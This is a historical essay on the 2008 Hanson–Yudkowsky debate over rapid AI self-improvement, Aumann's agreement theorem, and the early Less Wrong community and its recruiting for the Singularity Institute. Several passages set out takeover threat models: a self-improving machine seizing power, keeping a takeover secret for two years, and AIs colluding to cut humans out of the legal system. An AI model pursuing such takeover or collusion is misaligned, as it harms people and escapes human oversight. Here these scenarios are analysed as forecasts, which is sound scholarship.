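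Posting daily made mistakes more likely. In the essay on group selection, Yudkowsky tells a story about foxes and rabbits, then mentions in brackets that he has forgotten which species the biologists were arguing about, except that it wasn't those. The slip doesn't harm his argument, but one like it would matter more in the long series on quantum mechanics. There he takes a side in an unresolved dispute among physicists to show that Bayesian reasoning can reach conclusions sooner than ordinary scientific caution allows. Few of his readers could check his argument, and a disputed case is a poor way to demonstrate a method, because someone who doubts the method will also doubt the answer. The psychology in the essays has also held up unevenly, as has the field it came from.

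Defenders of the Sequences tend to point to their influence. *Read the Sequences* reports that people who joined effective altruism through university groups, without having read much of LessWrong, often dismissed the rationalist material as weird. It argues that this is a mistake, because many people who now do valuable work in the movement came to it through these essays. That influence is a reason to be curious about the essays, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. People still read them. The links under *"Science" as Curiosity-Stopper*, a 2007 post, include a March 2026 notice for the seventy-fourth meeting of a group that reads the Sequences together.

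## 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about AI

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether a machine could improve itself too fast for anyone to correct it. Hanson thought this very unlikely. They continued to disagree, although both believed that honest, careful people should not keep disagreeing about a fact once each knows what the other thinks.

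### Why Hanson studied bias

Hanson's own puzzle was how people who respect each other's abilities can keep disagreeing about facts. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) answer that people think too well of themselves. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People condemn this habit in others, so Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break rules of reasoning they expect others to follow, usually without noticing. The first version of the paper dates from 2001, five years before the blog. Cowen and Hanson thank Yudkowsky and Bostrom for comments, but the paper's examples are eyewitnesses, sociologists and school administrators.

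Hanson used this to argue that reducing bias should come before every other cause. In a talk that the economics site Econlib summarised in August 2007, he said that whatever cause you favour, other people probably disagree with you about it, and they are usually more right than you think. He concluded that you should try to reduce your chance of being wrong before you commit to a cause. This applies to AI risk as much as to any other cause. It also applies to overcoming bias, which few people rank first, so anyone who followed the advice strictly might never start on anything.

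The early blog reflected these interests. According to Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery*, it had fourteen planned authors, five of them from the field of prediction markets. The wiki page *Overcoming Bias* lists posts from early December 2006, including ones on overconfident managers, the minimum wage and a 1986 proposal for "idea futures", an older name for prediction markets. Concern about AI may have brought Yudkowsky to the blog, but Hanson had enough other reasons to start it.

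### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeover

Yudkowsky made his fullest argument for rapid self-improvement in the posts that he and Hanson later published together. He distinguished a designer from the things it designs. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did nothing to improve natural selection. People invented science, but they still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. In each case the designer hardly changed while its products accumulated. A machine that could rewrite its own program would be both designer and product, and Yudkowsky thought this would break with all earlier history.

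He gave a simple model in which the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. Let s be the speed of those computers, starting at 1. Normally s grows in proportion to itself, so ds/dt = ks, which is the familiar exponential growth of computing power. If the researchers also think s times faster, another factor of s comes in:

ds/dt = ks², so s = 1 / (1 − kt)

and s becomes infinite when t = 1/k. If speed would otherwise double every eighteen months, k is about 0.46 a year and the time is about 2.2 years. (Yudkowsky wrote the equation with logarithms, and did not claim that the growth would really continue to infinity.) This is much the same calculation he had made in 1996. It gave three years then because he let the researchers speed up only at the end of each doubling.

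Hanson replied that many things contribute to growth, and that anyone can make a curve go to infinity by picking two that speed each other up and leaving out the rest, including diminishing returns. Diminishing returns change the model's result. If improvements get harder to find in proportion to the speed already reached, the right-hand side has to be divided by s, and growth is only exponential again. If they get harder in proportion to the square of s, the speed rises by the same amount each year.

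Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that returns would not diminish so quickly. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a similar design, yet only humans build spacecraft. Natural selection produced this difference under roughly constant pressure, and each step apparently did not take far longer than the one before. He also saw no reason for improvement to stop at the human level, since neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and two years of posts on the blog had listed faults in human thinking.

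Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. A visible fault shows that something better is possible, but not that anyone will find it soon. He also explained the rise of humans differently. In a 2013 post he attributed it, like the later rise of farming and industry, mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. If he is right, the gap between chimpanzees and people comes largely from what millions of people have taught one another, and is much weaker evidence of what a single improved brain could do by itself.

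Hanson took Yudkowsky to expect a takeover within weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a week only sounds short to people, since a two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations in sequence in that time. That does not show that a week is long enough for a takeover. Yudkowsky then said his argument would work just as well if the takeover took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the machine after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years.

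### Hanson's case for shared gains

Hanson thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, probably first as "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. He thought the world economy might then double every week to month, about 200 to 800 times faster than the current rate, which Yudkowsky put at once every sixteen years. But Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that one hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, according to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate. Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

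Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep everything to itself until it can take over the world. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people improve computers, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Probably few people have ever had such a lead in such a general technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

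Hanson had already argued, in his 2006 criticism of Yudkowsky's chapter, that knowledge grows in the largest system whose members can share it. Animals share genes within a species, and people share ideas through language and trade, so a family or small firm gains far more from everyone else than it produces itself. On this view, an AI project would be an exception only if it could share knowledge internally far more easily than with outsiders and also learn much faster than the rest of the world combined.

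Hanson thought history supported his view. Over the last few million years, dozens of influences on growth came and went, but overall growth sped up greatly and lastingly only with humans, farming and industry. Each time, the winners displaced their rivals less completely than before, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky objected that the choice of cases decides the answer. He would compare a self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human minds, both of which left rivals far behind. Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people who used them, so in his view they did not test the idea. This is a serious objection, because three cases are few and none of them involved a new kind of mind, but Yudkowsky's list is even shorter. Hanson's better defence was that economists had tested their ideas about growth on many other problems,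 whereas nobody but Yudkowsky had used his theory of optimisation. Hanson called the theory's concepts "unvetted", and Yudkowsky replied that economists had vetted theirs only on human beings.

They disagreed mainly about whether intelligence depends more on a few powerful principles or on a mass of accumulated knowledge. Hanson called the first "architecture" and the second "content". If twenty great insights each made a system twice as effective, the total gain would be 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson thought that taking over the world would need a gain of about twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty-six doublings, and he had seen AI researchers mostly recombine old ideas. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would need to gain only two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, another technology that nobody had built, and that nanotechnology would supply the rest.

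Yudkowsky also argued that people could lose even if Hanson were right about growth and competition between AI projects prevented a single winner. Thousands of AIs might share their gains with one another without sharing them with people. They could read each other's programs, trust each other as people cannot, and agree to cut humans out of the legal system. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to weaken those rights by robbing people. That might restrain them, but property owners have often respected one another's rights while taking land from outsiders.

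### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that certain ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree. The theorem assumes that:

- both people revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem;
- they have the same prior, so they would believe the same things if they had the same information;
- their present estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

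Under these conditions the two estimates must be equal, even if the people have never shown each other their evidence.

Cowen and Hanson explain why with the example of John and Mary, who have each glimpsed a speeding car. John thinks it is X years old and Mary thinks it is Y. Many situations fit what the two know in common. John's reasons vary across these situations, but his estimate is always X, so someone who knew only that the real situation was one of them would average his estimates and get X. Averaging Mary's estimates in the same way gives Y. Both averages cover the same situations and start from the same prior, so X = Y.

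Yudkowsky used a coin to show how this works in conversation. Two people begin with a 50% chance of heads. One gets private evidence and announces 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The other takes this into account, adds independent evidence, and announces 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Going from 4 to 1/3 means multiplying by 1/12, so the second person's evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1. The first person can work this out and should now say 25% too.

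This process fails when one of them doubts the other's judgement. Suppose the second person thinks the first has overrated the evidence, and counts it as only 2 to 1 for heads. If the second person then answers 25%, their own evidence must be 6 to 1 for tails. But if the first person still trusts the original 4 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 6, or 40%. They still disagree because they differ on how well the first person judged the evidence.

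Cowen and Hanson report that most of the assumptions can be loosened. People who are nearly sure of each other's opinions should nearly agree, and the result is hard to avoid even for people who only wish they were perfect Bayesians. The exception is the common prior, because two people who start from different priors can disagree forever without breaking any rule of probability. But Cowen and Hanson find such a difference hard to justify when it amounts to each person believing from birth that he reasons better than others.

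### Why they did not converge

In November 2008, Econlib (2008) reported, Hanson warned readers against the pleasure of sharing an unusual belief with friends, calling the feeling "EVIL". During the debate, Yudkowsky remarked that he and Hanson had persistently disagreed even though both knew that disagreement was not allowed.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was ignoring the inner workings of minds. An economist's model could include more workers, or cheaper ones, but not workers whose brains had been enlarged or redesigned. He wondered whether Hanson objected to untested concepts or just disliked the conclusion, and suggested that some of the emotion came from Hanson's picture of a Friendly AI as a god who would rule everyone. He wrote that such arguments generally end in "psychoanalysis and noise". Either side can accuse the other of making plainly bad arguments, not listening, or trusting himself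 too much, as he said creationists do with scientists.

Hanson also considered people's motives for believing Yudkowsky's forecast, which he described as a heroic saga in which a small team of geniuses makes a god. He thought it flattered people who would like to be Einstein. Since most AI researchers and economists did not expect such a future, he asked what Yudkowsky knew that they didn't. Hanson recommends this kind of modesty in his work on disagreement, but he was no more modest than Yudkowsky when he forecast an economy that doubles every month. He proposed that his colleague Garrett Jones, who studied intelligence and growth, judge their disagreement. Yudkowsky was interested, but doubted that a specialist in human economies would have the right experience. They could not easily choose a judge because they disagreed about which field had the relevant experts.

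As in 2006, Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew about biases and still disagreed about AI risk. They are only two people, and they may have failed to agree because they were stubborn, but few of the blog's readers can have known its lessons better. Under the theorem, ideal reasoners with a common prior will agree, but that is little help to two people deciding whose sense of a good analogy to trust.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much else. Both thought that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and that somebody should work on making it friendly. Hanson approved of Yudkowsky working on this, and worried only that too many people would neglect other problems if they overrated this one. A 1% chance of danger justifies some work, so the two could support the same research while their estimates of that chance differed by a factor of ten or more.

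### The debate since 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2013 and 2014. He has not changed his mind much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later. Another economist, writing on Econlib about the published debate, agreed with him that change would be gradual but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible.

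Yudkowsky has conceded that AI based on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He treats this as a reason to expect more surprises of the same kind. It is also a reason to trust his account of how AI works a little less. In 2008 he said he was "emphatically not" using neural networks, and he expected progress to come from deep insight into intelligence. Hanson did no better. He called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and language models have come much closer to this than he expected. But they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, which fits his other claim that an AI would need to inherit a large share of what people already know.

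By 2025 there was some direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. In May, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had made one operation used in training Google's models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The feedback Yudkowsky described was therefore real, but it was small for the reason Hanson gave, which was that the rest of the process had not sped up. In a trial that the research group METR published in July, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, and by 2026 newer ones were writing much of the code at the companies that build them, but the trial is still a reason to doubt programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

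None of this settles how far one project could get ahead. Several companies have so far stayed fairly close to one another, as Hanson would expect, and they need a vast amount of hardware, which makes a takeover from somebody's basement hard to imagine. But Yudkowsky's firmest prediction is about machines well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, so slow or shared progress by weaker systems cannot refute it. He is less sure what happens below that level.

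## 2009 to 2010: Less Wrong and the stated reasons for creating rationalists

Within weeks of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky decided that he had been writing too much about AI. On 9 February 2009 he told readers of Overcoming Bias that Less Wrong, the site he was about to move to, would at his request ban discussion of Friendly AI and the Singularity for its first two months. In the same post he admitted that one of his several ulterior motives for writing about rationality was to produce rationalists and then try to recruit some of them to his cause.

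### A blog that its readers wrote

Yudkowsky wanted other people to develop the subject without him, which a personal blog would not have allowed. Less Wrong therefore ran on software like that of Reddit, a discussion site where members vote each other's contributions up or down. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own blog. According to LessWrong Wiki, the new site had more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak.

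Other people began writing posts as soon as they could. LessWrong Wiki's *2009 Articles* lists a post in which Yudkowsky announces that members can now post. He wrote only two of the next eleven posts, one of them titled *Slow down a little... maybe?* Five other people wrote the remaining nine, on subjects such as checklists, whether blind review slows down science, and whether it is rational to take psilocybin. One of the five was Yvain, the pen name of Scott Alexander, who later became one of the community's best-known writers.

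Yudkowsky spent much of March and April on *The Craft and the Community*, a series of posts about how a group could improve its members' reasoning and check whether it had succeeded. He complained that a rationalist gets less systematic training in thinking than a first-dan black belt gets in hitting people. He also warned against following the example of psychotherapy, where for a long time nobody measured results well and therapists won prestige by founding new schools. He wanted measures that a teacher could apply to each of a hundred students, and others that would work even when people had a strong incentive to cheat.

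The series covers many topics with no obvious connection to AI, including diets, the shortage of women in such groups, and why atheists are worse than Catholics at organising relief after a tidal wave. One post describes how breeders who select the hens that lay the most eggs can end up with hens that succeed at their neighbours' expense, while breeders who select whole groups of hens get more eggs. Yudkowsky thought that rationalists might likewise have to be good in groups, although most of his essays were about individuals.

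He ended by saying that he had mainly developed the skills needed to explain minds in terms of simpler parts, such as telling real explanations from fake ones. Other people, he said, would have to work out how to overcome weakness of will, coordinate groups, and teach and test the skills. One would expect this selection from someone who had picked up his techniques while thinking about AI, and it left a great deal for the people who later ran workshops to develop.

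### Two months without AI

Members knew about the ban. One quoted the site's "About" page at the time, which asked people not to mention the Singularity or artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009, "to prevent topic drift". LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named* gives the same end date. Since the ban was to last two months, an end date in late April suggests that the site opened to the public around the beginning of March rather than in February.

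Members enforced the ban on discussing AI themselves. In a discussion of unusual beliefs, one man listed his views on AI, including that logic would hardly matter to it and that large-scale brain simulation would not work. Another member told him that these topics had to wait until May. A third was astonished to learn that Less Wrong had a schedule, and someone else asked whether the ban covered Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about a being that predicts people's choices. One member proposed a sister site, built with the same software, where people could discuss AI. Anna Salamon thought the idea worth considering because it would let Less Wrong remain a separate rationalist community even after May.

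Yudkowsky gave several reasons for the ban. He apologised to readers with no interest in the Singularity for having "polluted" their blog with things he had wanted to say for years. He also feared that a forum meant for a general audience would narrow its subject until it disappeared. He wrote most about what he called the mental health risks of Friendly AI, particularly his impression that the idea drained people's enthusiasm for everything else.

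Yudkowsky's example was handing out flyers. Before anyone can switch on a Friendly AI, theorists have to work out the theory and programmers have to build it. Finding the theorists and the money to pay them requires a movement, and a movement may need somebody to hand out flyers. A person who believes that flyers will make people more rational and might also help to save the world has more reason to hand them out than a person who believes only the first. Yet Yudkowsky had found that people who held both beliefs were less willing to do it, because the work seemed trivial beside the final goal, while people who simply wanted to spread rationality could enjoy it.

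A reader objected that nobody can faithfully serve a stated purpose while also pursuing a hidden one, because the best choice for one will not generally be the best for the other. Yudkowsky replied that the reader should imagine people who are not perfect Bayesians. He seems to have meant that, with real people, pursuing a goal directly can be a poor way to reach it. Suppose a blog entirely about AI attracts 500 readers and recruits 10% of them, or 50 people. A blog about rationality that occasionally mentions AI might attract 10,000 readers and recruit 1%, or 100 people. Someone who cared only about recruits would choose the second blog, so Yudkowsky's restraint in writing about AI does not show that he had stopped recruiting.

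He was open about this. He wrote that one has to care about the rationalist community for its own sake and be willing not to recruit everyone. After the ban, he wanted Friendly AI to be one cause among several on the site, and he expected members to vote down anyone who kept steering conversations towards a favourite cause. One reader who had arrived two months earlier for the AI posts begged him to bring them back.

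### Supporters, researchers, or better thinking for every cause

The most quoted statement of motive comes from *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, which Yudkowsky published in late March 2009, while the ban was in force. He writes that after years of bogging down, he threw up his hands and "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". In programming, to recurse is to deal with a task by first dealing with a smaller task of the same kind. He adds that many of the rationalists he creates will not be interested in his own project, "and that's fine".

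The current, edited text of the post names MIRI, which was still called the Singularity Institute in 2009. Yudkowsky may not have used that name either. According to LessWrong Wiki, members sometimes called the organisation "The Institute that Must Not be Named" during the ban. A summary of the post in *The Craft and the Community* mentions only "my own work". All of these refer to the same organisation, so the edit doesn't change the stated motive.

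Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting to create rationalists are less clear. His statements combine three aims: to win supporters for his institute, to find researchers for it, and to improve people's thinking whatever cause they work for. A blog could achieve any one of these aims without achieving the others.

The best evidence that Yudkowsky wanted supporters is an interview he gave to the mathematician John Baez in 2011. He said he had spent a few years struggling to get other people involved before realising that he had to explain the basics before they could follow the advanced arguments. Saving the world through AI research, he said, could not compete with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience knew about scope neglect, the affect heuristic and marginal expected utility, which is roughly how much good one more dollar can be expected to do. People need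 these ideas to choose between charities, but they would need to know much more to design an AI.

In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, a post in the 2009 series, Yudkowsky describes someone with a "rationalist cause" who wonders how the Raelians, a religion based on flying saucers, can attract tens of thousands of people when his own cause can't get a thousand. Yudkowsky doesn't think the cause should copy them by adding some nonsense. He thinks the difference is partly because people like his readers announce their disagreements but keep their support to themselves. After an appeal for money, people who refused published their reasons while donors said nothing in public, so every donor felt alone.

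The ideas he told Baez about do not by themselves favour giving to AI research. Someone who has learned to compare charities by the good they do per dollar might give to malaria prevention, which has results that people can count. To prefer AI research, a donor must also estimate how likely disaster is and how much the research would help. Hanson knew all the basics but put the danger much lower than Yudkowsky did.

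Yudkowsky told Baez that the Singularity Institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people since he started teaching the basics, but he gave no figures. The institute was also doing other things in those years, including holding its Singularity Summit, so his essays may not fully explain the change. The New Atlantis reported that he spoke at the 2009 Summit on "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", combining the two subjects a few months after he had separated them on Less Wrong.

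There is less evidence that Yudkowsky was looking for researchers. The community's own history gives this as his main purpose, but it dates from years later. In the interview he spoke only of "interesting people", who could be donors, organisers or mathematicians. The post announcing the ban is better evidence, because one step in his chain is to recruit theorists, and another is for mathematically able people to understand thoroughly that minds are part of nature. A search for researchers would also explain why his essays go so far into reductionism and quantum mechanics, which donors don't need to know about. A large audience would help him find researchers only if it included a few unusual people.

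*Common Interest of Many Causes* mostly supports the aim of improving everyone's thinking. Yudkowsky argues that many causes are hard to appreciate without a little more rationality than usual, and gives atheism and the legalisation of marijuana as examples. These causes are largely unrelated, but if supporters of each spend some time teaching people to face uncomfortable truths, each group benefits from the other's work, and they could even share teaching materials. This requires each group to keep quiet about its own cause for a while and accept that some of the people it teaches will go elsewhere.

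Yudkowsky also thought groups should stop claiming that their own cause was the best. The president of one organisation had told him that its message, "This is the best thing you can do", had brought little success, while the X Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for inventions, had done very well by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do. Yudkowsky concluded that claiming to be best adds little motivation and makes people think of all the other good things they could support. He thought hearing about another cause may persuade people to give more in total, because they don't treat their money as a single fund, though he knew that a dollar given to one charity can't go to another. He did set limits. He doubted that teaching salsa dancing would count as work for human progress, and he thought the shared materials could stop mentioning a group if it refused to mention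 other causes to the people it had taught.

This was generous, and probably sincere. Yudkowsky also wrote that if the problem of Friendly AI did not exist, he would be devoting nearly his whole life to human rationality, and would have got further with it. But other causes were slow to take up the offer. Some time later, a reader noticed that many individuals on Less Wrong had other interests, but the Singularity Institute was the only organised cause there, although Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that others would be welcome. Another reader had told Salamon at a meeting in London that the site should separate from the institute. This reader thought "a community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality" was an excellent mission and should come first.

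The 2009 and 2011 statements agree that a direct appeal failed and that teaching followed. They differ about whom the teaching was for, perhaps because in 2011 Baez had asked Yudkowsky about his own goals, so he had little reason to discuss anyone else's. The 2009 statements are better evidence about Less Wrong because Yudkowsky made them while setting the site's rules, and he told readers about the recruiting when it would have been easier to leave it out.

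### Alexander's doubt about practical benefits

On 9 April 2009, Scott Alexander questioned whether the training did anybody much practical good. In *Extreme Rationality* (Alexander, 2009), he grants that an intelligent person who knows some science is far better off than someone completely irrational, but asks what the special techniques of Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong add. He counts money, status, popularity and scientific discovery as practical benefits, but not philosophy, truth, winning debates or the pleasure of understanding things. His own thinking had become much clearer, but the only practical gain he could name was an interest in evolutionary psychology that might have helped him socially.

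When a member called Vladimir Nesov asked people to list how the techniques had improved their lives, only a handful answered, and most named nothing very practical. Salamon had an impressive list, but she was surprised to see so few others, since she expected the placebo effect alone to have cured some headaches. Alexander also looked at the followers of Alfred Korzybski, who had studied similar techniques decades earlier without producing an unusual number of geniuses. The only follower he knew of who had built a fortune on Korzybski's ideas was L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, and Alexander thought Hubbard had discarded their substance.

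Alexander gives several reasons why better reasoning might not lead to success. Many people already know what they should do but lack the willpower to do it, so improving their decisions changes little. People who think wildly about politics or religion often become careful when their own business is at stake. People can also use many skills without explicit reasoning, and a pool player can play well without having studied the equations for how the balls move. Luck, height and dress also affect success.

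He guesses that the correlation between this kind of training and success is about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in a field such as finance. If both are normally distributed, someone better trained than 84% of people could expect to be more successful than about 54% of them, or about 58% if the correlation is 0.2. He also tracked his own conscious decisions for several days. He hardly ever used the special techniques, and when he did, he often didn't follow the conclusion. He admits that this experiment was very poorly controlled.

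One reader replied with a list of mistakes that people could easily avoid, such as training for years for a job without looking up what it pays, or tailgating while staying out of the sea for fear of sharks. Another answered that a short reminder would prevent these mistakes as well as the whole archive would, and that the archive took at least 256 times longer to read. A third objected to judging by famous successes. If people could get rich only by winning the lottery, all the rich would be people who had made a bad bet, even though sensible people did better on average. This objection weakens Alexander's point about history, but not the evidence from the poor response to Nesov's question.

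Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the doubt earlier in *The Craft and the Community*. The theorems about probability and decisions describe perfect reasoners, and none of them guarantees that a person who becomes slightly more like one will do slightly better. A person might do worse at first and see large gains only after much more progress. He thought he had seen such gains in a few specialised applications. The argument is correct as far as it goes, but it is dangerous for a teacher to rely on. If every student who fails to benefit is said not to have gone far enough, no result could count against the training, and belief in it would fail Yudkowsky's own standard that a belief should predict what one will observe.

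Alexander's objection weakens the case for rationality as self-help more than it weakens Yudkowsky's reason for teaching it. Judging AI risk means finding out what is true, which Alexander excluded from his list of benefits. It is also remote from daily life, like the political and philosophical questions on which he thinks otherwise sensible people go wrong. On his account, then, training may be most useful for questions of this kind, but these are also questions where people cannot easily check whether the training has worked. Another contributor noticed that much of Yudkowsky's material came from his attempts to solve AI problems, and wondered if it had merely produced a community of people who like talking about philosophy.

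### The researcher who wrote instead of researching

Yudkowsky was paid to work on preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone, so one could reasonably ask why he was writing about biases. In December 2009, mormon2 made the bluntest version of this complaint in *A question of rationality*. Until about 2006, Yudkowsky had worked on the theory of Friendly AI and on designs that he later mostly discarded. He then blogged for years, and by late 2009 his main project was a book on rationality. He had also declined to publish the mathematics of a theory of rational choice that he said he had developed. According to mormon2, either the book was a distraction or the world was not really at stake.

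Several members thought that mormon2, who had a history of rudeness, did not deserve an answer. In a reply that is evidently his, Yudkowsky conceded that the question would be fair in other circumstances, but declined to justify himself there. The reply did not satisfy a donor who had given the institute around $1,500. He had wondered more than once whether the money would do more good elsewhere, since the institute did not seem to be accomplishing much. His worry had recently eased, mostly because of what people other than Yudkowsky were doing. Someone from the institute apologised to him for the lack of reports and promised a web page about its work.

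Other readers made the case for writing. One suggested that Yudkowsky might not be clever enough to solve the problem alone, and that although he couldn't create clever people, he could make some clever people more rational and hope that a few joined him. Another asked mormon2 to imagine that every six months of blogging caused ten smart people to work on the problem. If each was as productive as Yudkowsky, the ten would make up for his lost six months in about eighteen days. But the reader had invented the figure of ten, and if three years of writing produced a single researcher who was half as productive, making up the lost time would take six years. mormon2 answered that a serious researcher would publish papers and look for colleagues directly, and that Less Wrong showed that blogging attracted the wrong people.

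When Yudkowsky spoke to Baez in 2011, he still regarded the writing as an interruption. He planned to finish the book, spend at least a year studying mathematics, and then return for good to the question of how a machine could rewrite itself while keeping its goals. He did not finish the book in the form he described, and MIRI published the collected essays in 2015 instead.

Another reader criticized the site as a whole. He thought that if someone had read all of Less Wrong and still didn't want to support the institute, either that person had failed to understand it or Less Wrong had failed to convey its most important message. He concluded that the institute should listen to readers who disagreed with it. This is good advice, but it assumes that the most important message was about AI. Yudkowsky had said that readers could learn from him and leave for other causes, so a reader who did that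 might have understood him well.

### *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

In February 2010, when he was supposed to be writing his book, Yudkowsky began a novel called *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. It retells J. K. Rowling's story with one change in Harry's childhood. His aunt has married an Oxford professor, so Harry grows up with science books and arrives at the school of magic wanting to test how spells work. Yudkowsky published the chapters free on a fan-fiction site as he wrote them, under the pen name Less Wrong, and finished in March 2015.

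Many chapters teach a lesson from the essays. On the train to school, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and that she can find it by proposing other sets of three. She guesses that each number is two more than the one before and proposes sets that fit her guess, and Harry tells her each time that the set follows the rule. But the rule is only that the numbers increase. To discover this, she needed to try a set that she expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 50. The psychologist Peter Wason devised this test around 1960, and only about a fifth of his subjects found the rule at their first attempt.

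The novel could therefore reach people who would never have opened an essay on confirmation bias, and it contains almost nothing about AI. Readers who followed the pen name to Less Wrong had usually come for the story or for the way Harry thinks, and encountered the argument about AI only later, if at all. The novel was an even less direct way to recruit people than the blog, but it was probably the most effective way Yudkowsky had yet tried to teach everybody to think better.

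Because the author decides how Harry's experiments turn out, a reader can enjoy his successes without learning whether the methods work. Yudkowsky himself had warned against treating invented stories as evidence. He partly guarded against this problem by making Harry arrogant and often wrong, and by using real experiments such as Wason's, though readers can still recognise Hermione's mistake much more easily than they can notice their own.

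The novel also makes it harder to say whether Yudkowsky ever moved from writing to research, as he had promised. According to LessWrong Wiki, the institute had enough supporters around 2013 for him to concentrate on AI research instead of building a community. But EA Forum says that he switched his main effort to writing fan fiction around that time.

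## 2008 to 2011: Anna Salamon and the first training in person

Anna Salamon brought some of Yudkowsky's readers to California to live and work together. According to a 2016 *New York Times* article quoted in Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, she had worked at the Singularity Institute since 2008. Yudkowsky kept finding that people dismissed AI risk or struggled to think clearly about it, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this.

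By then she had been thinking about teaching for at least two years. In spring 2009 she invited Less Wrong readers to spend the summer working for the institute, in a post exempt from the site's ban on discussing AI because the summer was so close. One of the possible projects in *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* (Salamon, 2009) was to help build or test "useful rationality curricula". (SIAI stands for the institute's full name.)

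### What Salamon wanted from recruits

Most of the other projects concerned AI directly. Salamon wanted forecasts that gave wide probability ranges and took account of research on bias. She also wanted academic papers on how fast a machine might overtake people, on the economics of AI software, and on which goals a machine could easily end up with and how many of those would conflict with human values. Yudkowsky had largely assumed an answer to the question about goals in the Sequences, and he and Hanson had just failed to agree about the speed. Salamon listed both as subjects for research, which gave sceptics less to object to.

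In these calls she spent little time arguing that AI was dangerous and more time persuading people who already thought so that they could be useful. They needed persuading because Yudkowsky had warned, in a document from about 2002, that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough to build a Friendly AI. Several readers said the document had convinced them that the institute only had use for geniuses and donors. Salamon wrote that timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it", and told people to apply even if they doubted themselves, because losing a capable person would be far worse than spending time on one more application.

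Yudkowsky admitted that his document needed updating. He added that Salamon and the people around Michael Vassar could cooperate with far more people than he himself could. The podcast host Liron Shapira describes Vassar as the institute's president around 2010.

Salamon gave her clearest account of why the work required rationality in a reply to an eighteen-year-old high school dropout who had asked which skills to develop. She wrote that to help at all, people must be unusually good at weighing evidence fairly on confusing questions they feel strongly about. They must also take abstract evidence about remote things seriously enough to feel and act on it. She warned that someone who reasons as badly as 95% of people may do more harm by acting on abstract conclusions than by ignoring them. She then recommended mathematics, physics or programming, along with sales skills, management experience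 and regular exercise.

Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter was mostly about judging a risk correctly. But in 2001 he had known that his own project could end in disaster, and this knowledge had hardly changed his plans. Salamon wanted to train people to act on what they knew, which is much harder to teach through a blog.

### The visiting fellows and the way to Berkeley

Fifteen Less Wrong members spent part of the summer of 2009 in a big house in Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley. That December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (Salamon, 2009) announced that people could now come at any time of year. The institute would cover their room and board, and airfare if they needed it, but pay them nothing else.

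Some fellows worked on decision theory or on anthropic inference, which is about what people can conclude from their existence as observers. Others wrote papers, improved the Less Wrong wiki or made videos about AI risk. Fellows also worked on *The Uncertain Future*, a website that calculates what follows from the probabilities visitors assign to various events. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, Salamon told applicants that she expected the 2010 fellows to help at that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco (Salamon, 2010).

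A software developer from Sweden used his vacation to join the first group for five weeks. He had worried that he wasn't talented enough, but found that he could offer the patience to keep working on a project. He worked on the two websites and on papers with other members, read a great deal, and argued about strange decision theories. That autumn he returned to the house and looked for a programming job nearby, planning to donate part of his salary and stay close to the institute's projects. Another of that summer's interns later came back as a volunteer, mostly to write, including academic papers, and found being around the others far more motivating than following the same ideas online.

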